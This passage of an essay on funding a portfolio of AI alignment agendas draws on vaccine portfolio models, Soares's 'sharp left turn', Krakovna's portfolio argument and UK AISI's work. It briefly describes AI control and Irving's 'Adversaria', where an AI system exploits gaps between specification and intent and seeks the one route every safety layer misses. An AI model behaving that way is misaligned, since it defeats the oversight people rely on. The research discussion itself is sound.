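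An academic field is a rough guide to assumptions, just as a platform was a rough guide to what could go wrong with a vaccine. Still, the three projects AISI chose as examples seem to rest on different assumptions. One is LawZero's Scientist AI, with its readable reasoning. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, which presumably will help only if the systems respond to incentives roughly as economic models predict. In the third, the physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli want to make training more predictable, but they still have to find out whether that gives developers more control.

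The fund also supports AI control, which is meant to prevent a system from doing harm even if it tries to (UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*). Control can work even if alignment fails, so it is more of a backup than another alignment technique would be, though it still requires that the system be unable to defeat the restrictions.

Companies may be less varied. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental, though they have an interest in saying so because they are raising money for an alternative. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate teams at Google DeepMind for oversight, interpretability, automated alignment research and loss of control. But the list doesn't show how varied the research is, because teams with different names may rely on the same assumptions.

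### A difficulty that every agenda may share

Some researchers think that alignment has its own version of the nested model's "overall" hurdle, and that most agendas ignore it.

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, described a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems become generally capable quite quickly and their new abilities carry over to new situations much better than their alignment does. He expects this to happen at some point and to break methods that had worked until then. A common analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave people a sex drive, which led to children until people had contraception. Soares reviewed a range of research proposals to explain why he thought the problem was neglected, though he found some more promising. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him.

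*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes the related complaint that newer research groups, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, have correlated approaches, partly because these groups all work within the current style of machine learning.

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like. Some of the research would turn out to be useless, but a portfolio "makes it more likely that at least some of us will be right".

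These positions conflict less than they seem. Suppose Soares is probably right, and methods of the usual kind have only a 30% chance of surviving the sharp left turn. If they survive, each agenda has an independent 35% chance of success. Five such agendas have a 27% chance of producing at least one success, and a sixth adds about 1 percentage point. An agenda that doesn't depend on the same condition adds 7 points, even if its own chance of success is only 10%. Soares's argument is a strong reason not to fund more agendas of the usual kind, but also a reason to look for unusual ones. Krakovna likewise wanted to find reasonable assumptions that few teams were exploring.

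Dung and Mai's table gives Soares some support. His worry combines two of their conditions, a jump in capability and bad generalisation, and every technique except possibly Scientist AI is vulnerable to at least one of them. The table can't show how likely that combination is. Soares's prediction is about systems that nobody has built, and researchers disagree about it. AISI's alignment team favours a broad portfolio but is hardly optimistic about current tools. UK AISI describes no known technical safeguard as reliable once AI matches people across most tasks.

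Irving treats the question as open, and in his talk he described two worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal. In "Basinland", alignment is difficult, but a system that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to settle there, and several partial solutions can add up to a full one.

Defence in depth is worth far more in Basinland than in Adversaria. A vaccine's weaknesses are mostly accidental, and there is no particular reason for different vaccines to share them. In Adversaria, the AI system would look for the one route that every layer misses, so a low correlation between the layers' failures in ordinary tests would be falsely reassuring. Irving favours methods that would help in either world, such as interpretability, and research that would show which world we are in.

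### What still applies

The vaccine models' figures of 27 candidates and two per platform don't show how many agendas to fund, because they depend on prices, deadlines and odds that have no counterpart in alignment research. Maximising the chance of at least one success is also a poor goal unless one success would be enough and people could recognise it.

The advice to look past labels does apply to alignment agendas. Following it requires a list of what each agenda assumes, which researchers can write and debate without agreeing on any probabilities. AISI's alignment team already does part of this work by sketching the argument that would have to hold for a system built with a given method to be safe, then looking for gaps in it. Comparing two such sketches would show which assumptions they share.

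Shared assumptions also make it more valuable to test the assumptions themselves. If research could establish whether assumption 1 is true before the funder that can afford two agendas has to choose, its average chance of at least one success would be 68%, compared with 58% for choosing A and C without the research. The funder should back A and B if the assumption is true, for a 75% chance, and C and another agenda like it if the assumption is false, for a 52.5% chance. The 68% average is almost as high as the 69% chance from funding A, B and C together without the research.

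This strategy was rarely practical in the vaccine models, because a government that waited for results lost months of a pandemic. Alignment funders may have more time, though nobody knows how much. The gain also depends on getting a reliable answer. Nearly every technique in Dung and Mai's table assumes safe generalisation, which is among the hardest assumptions to test before the relevant systems exist.
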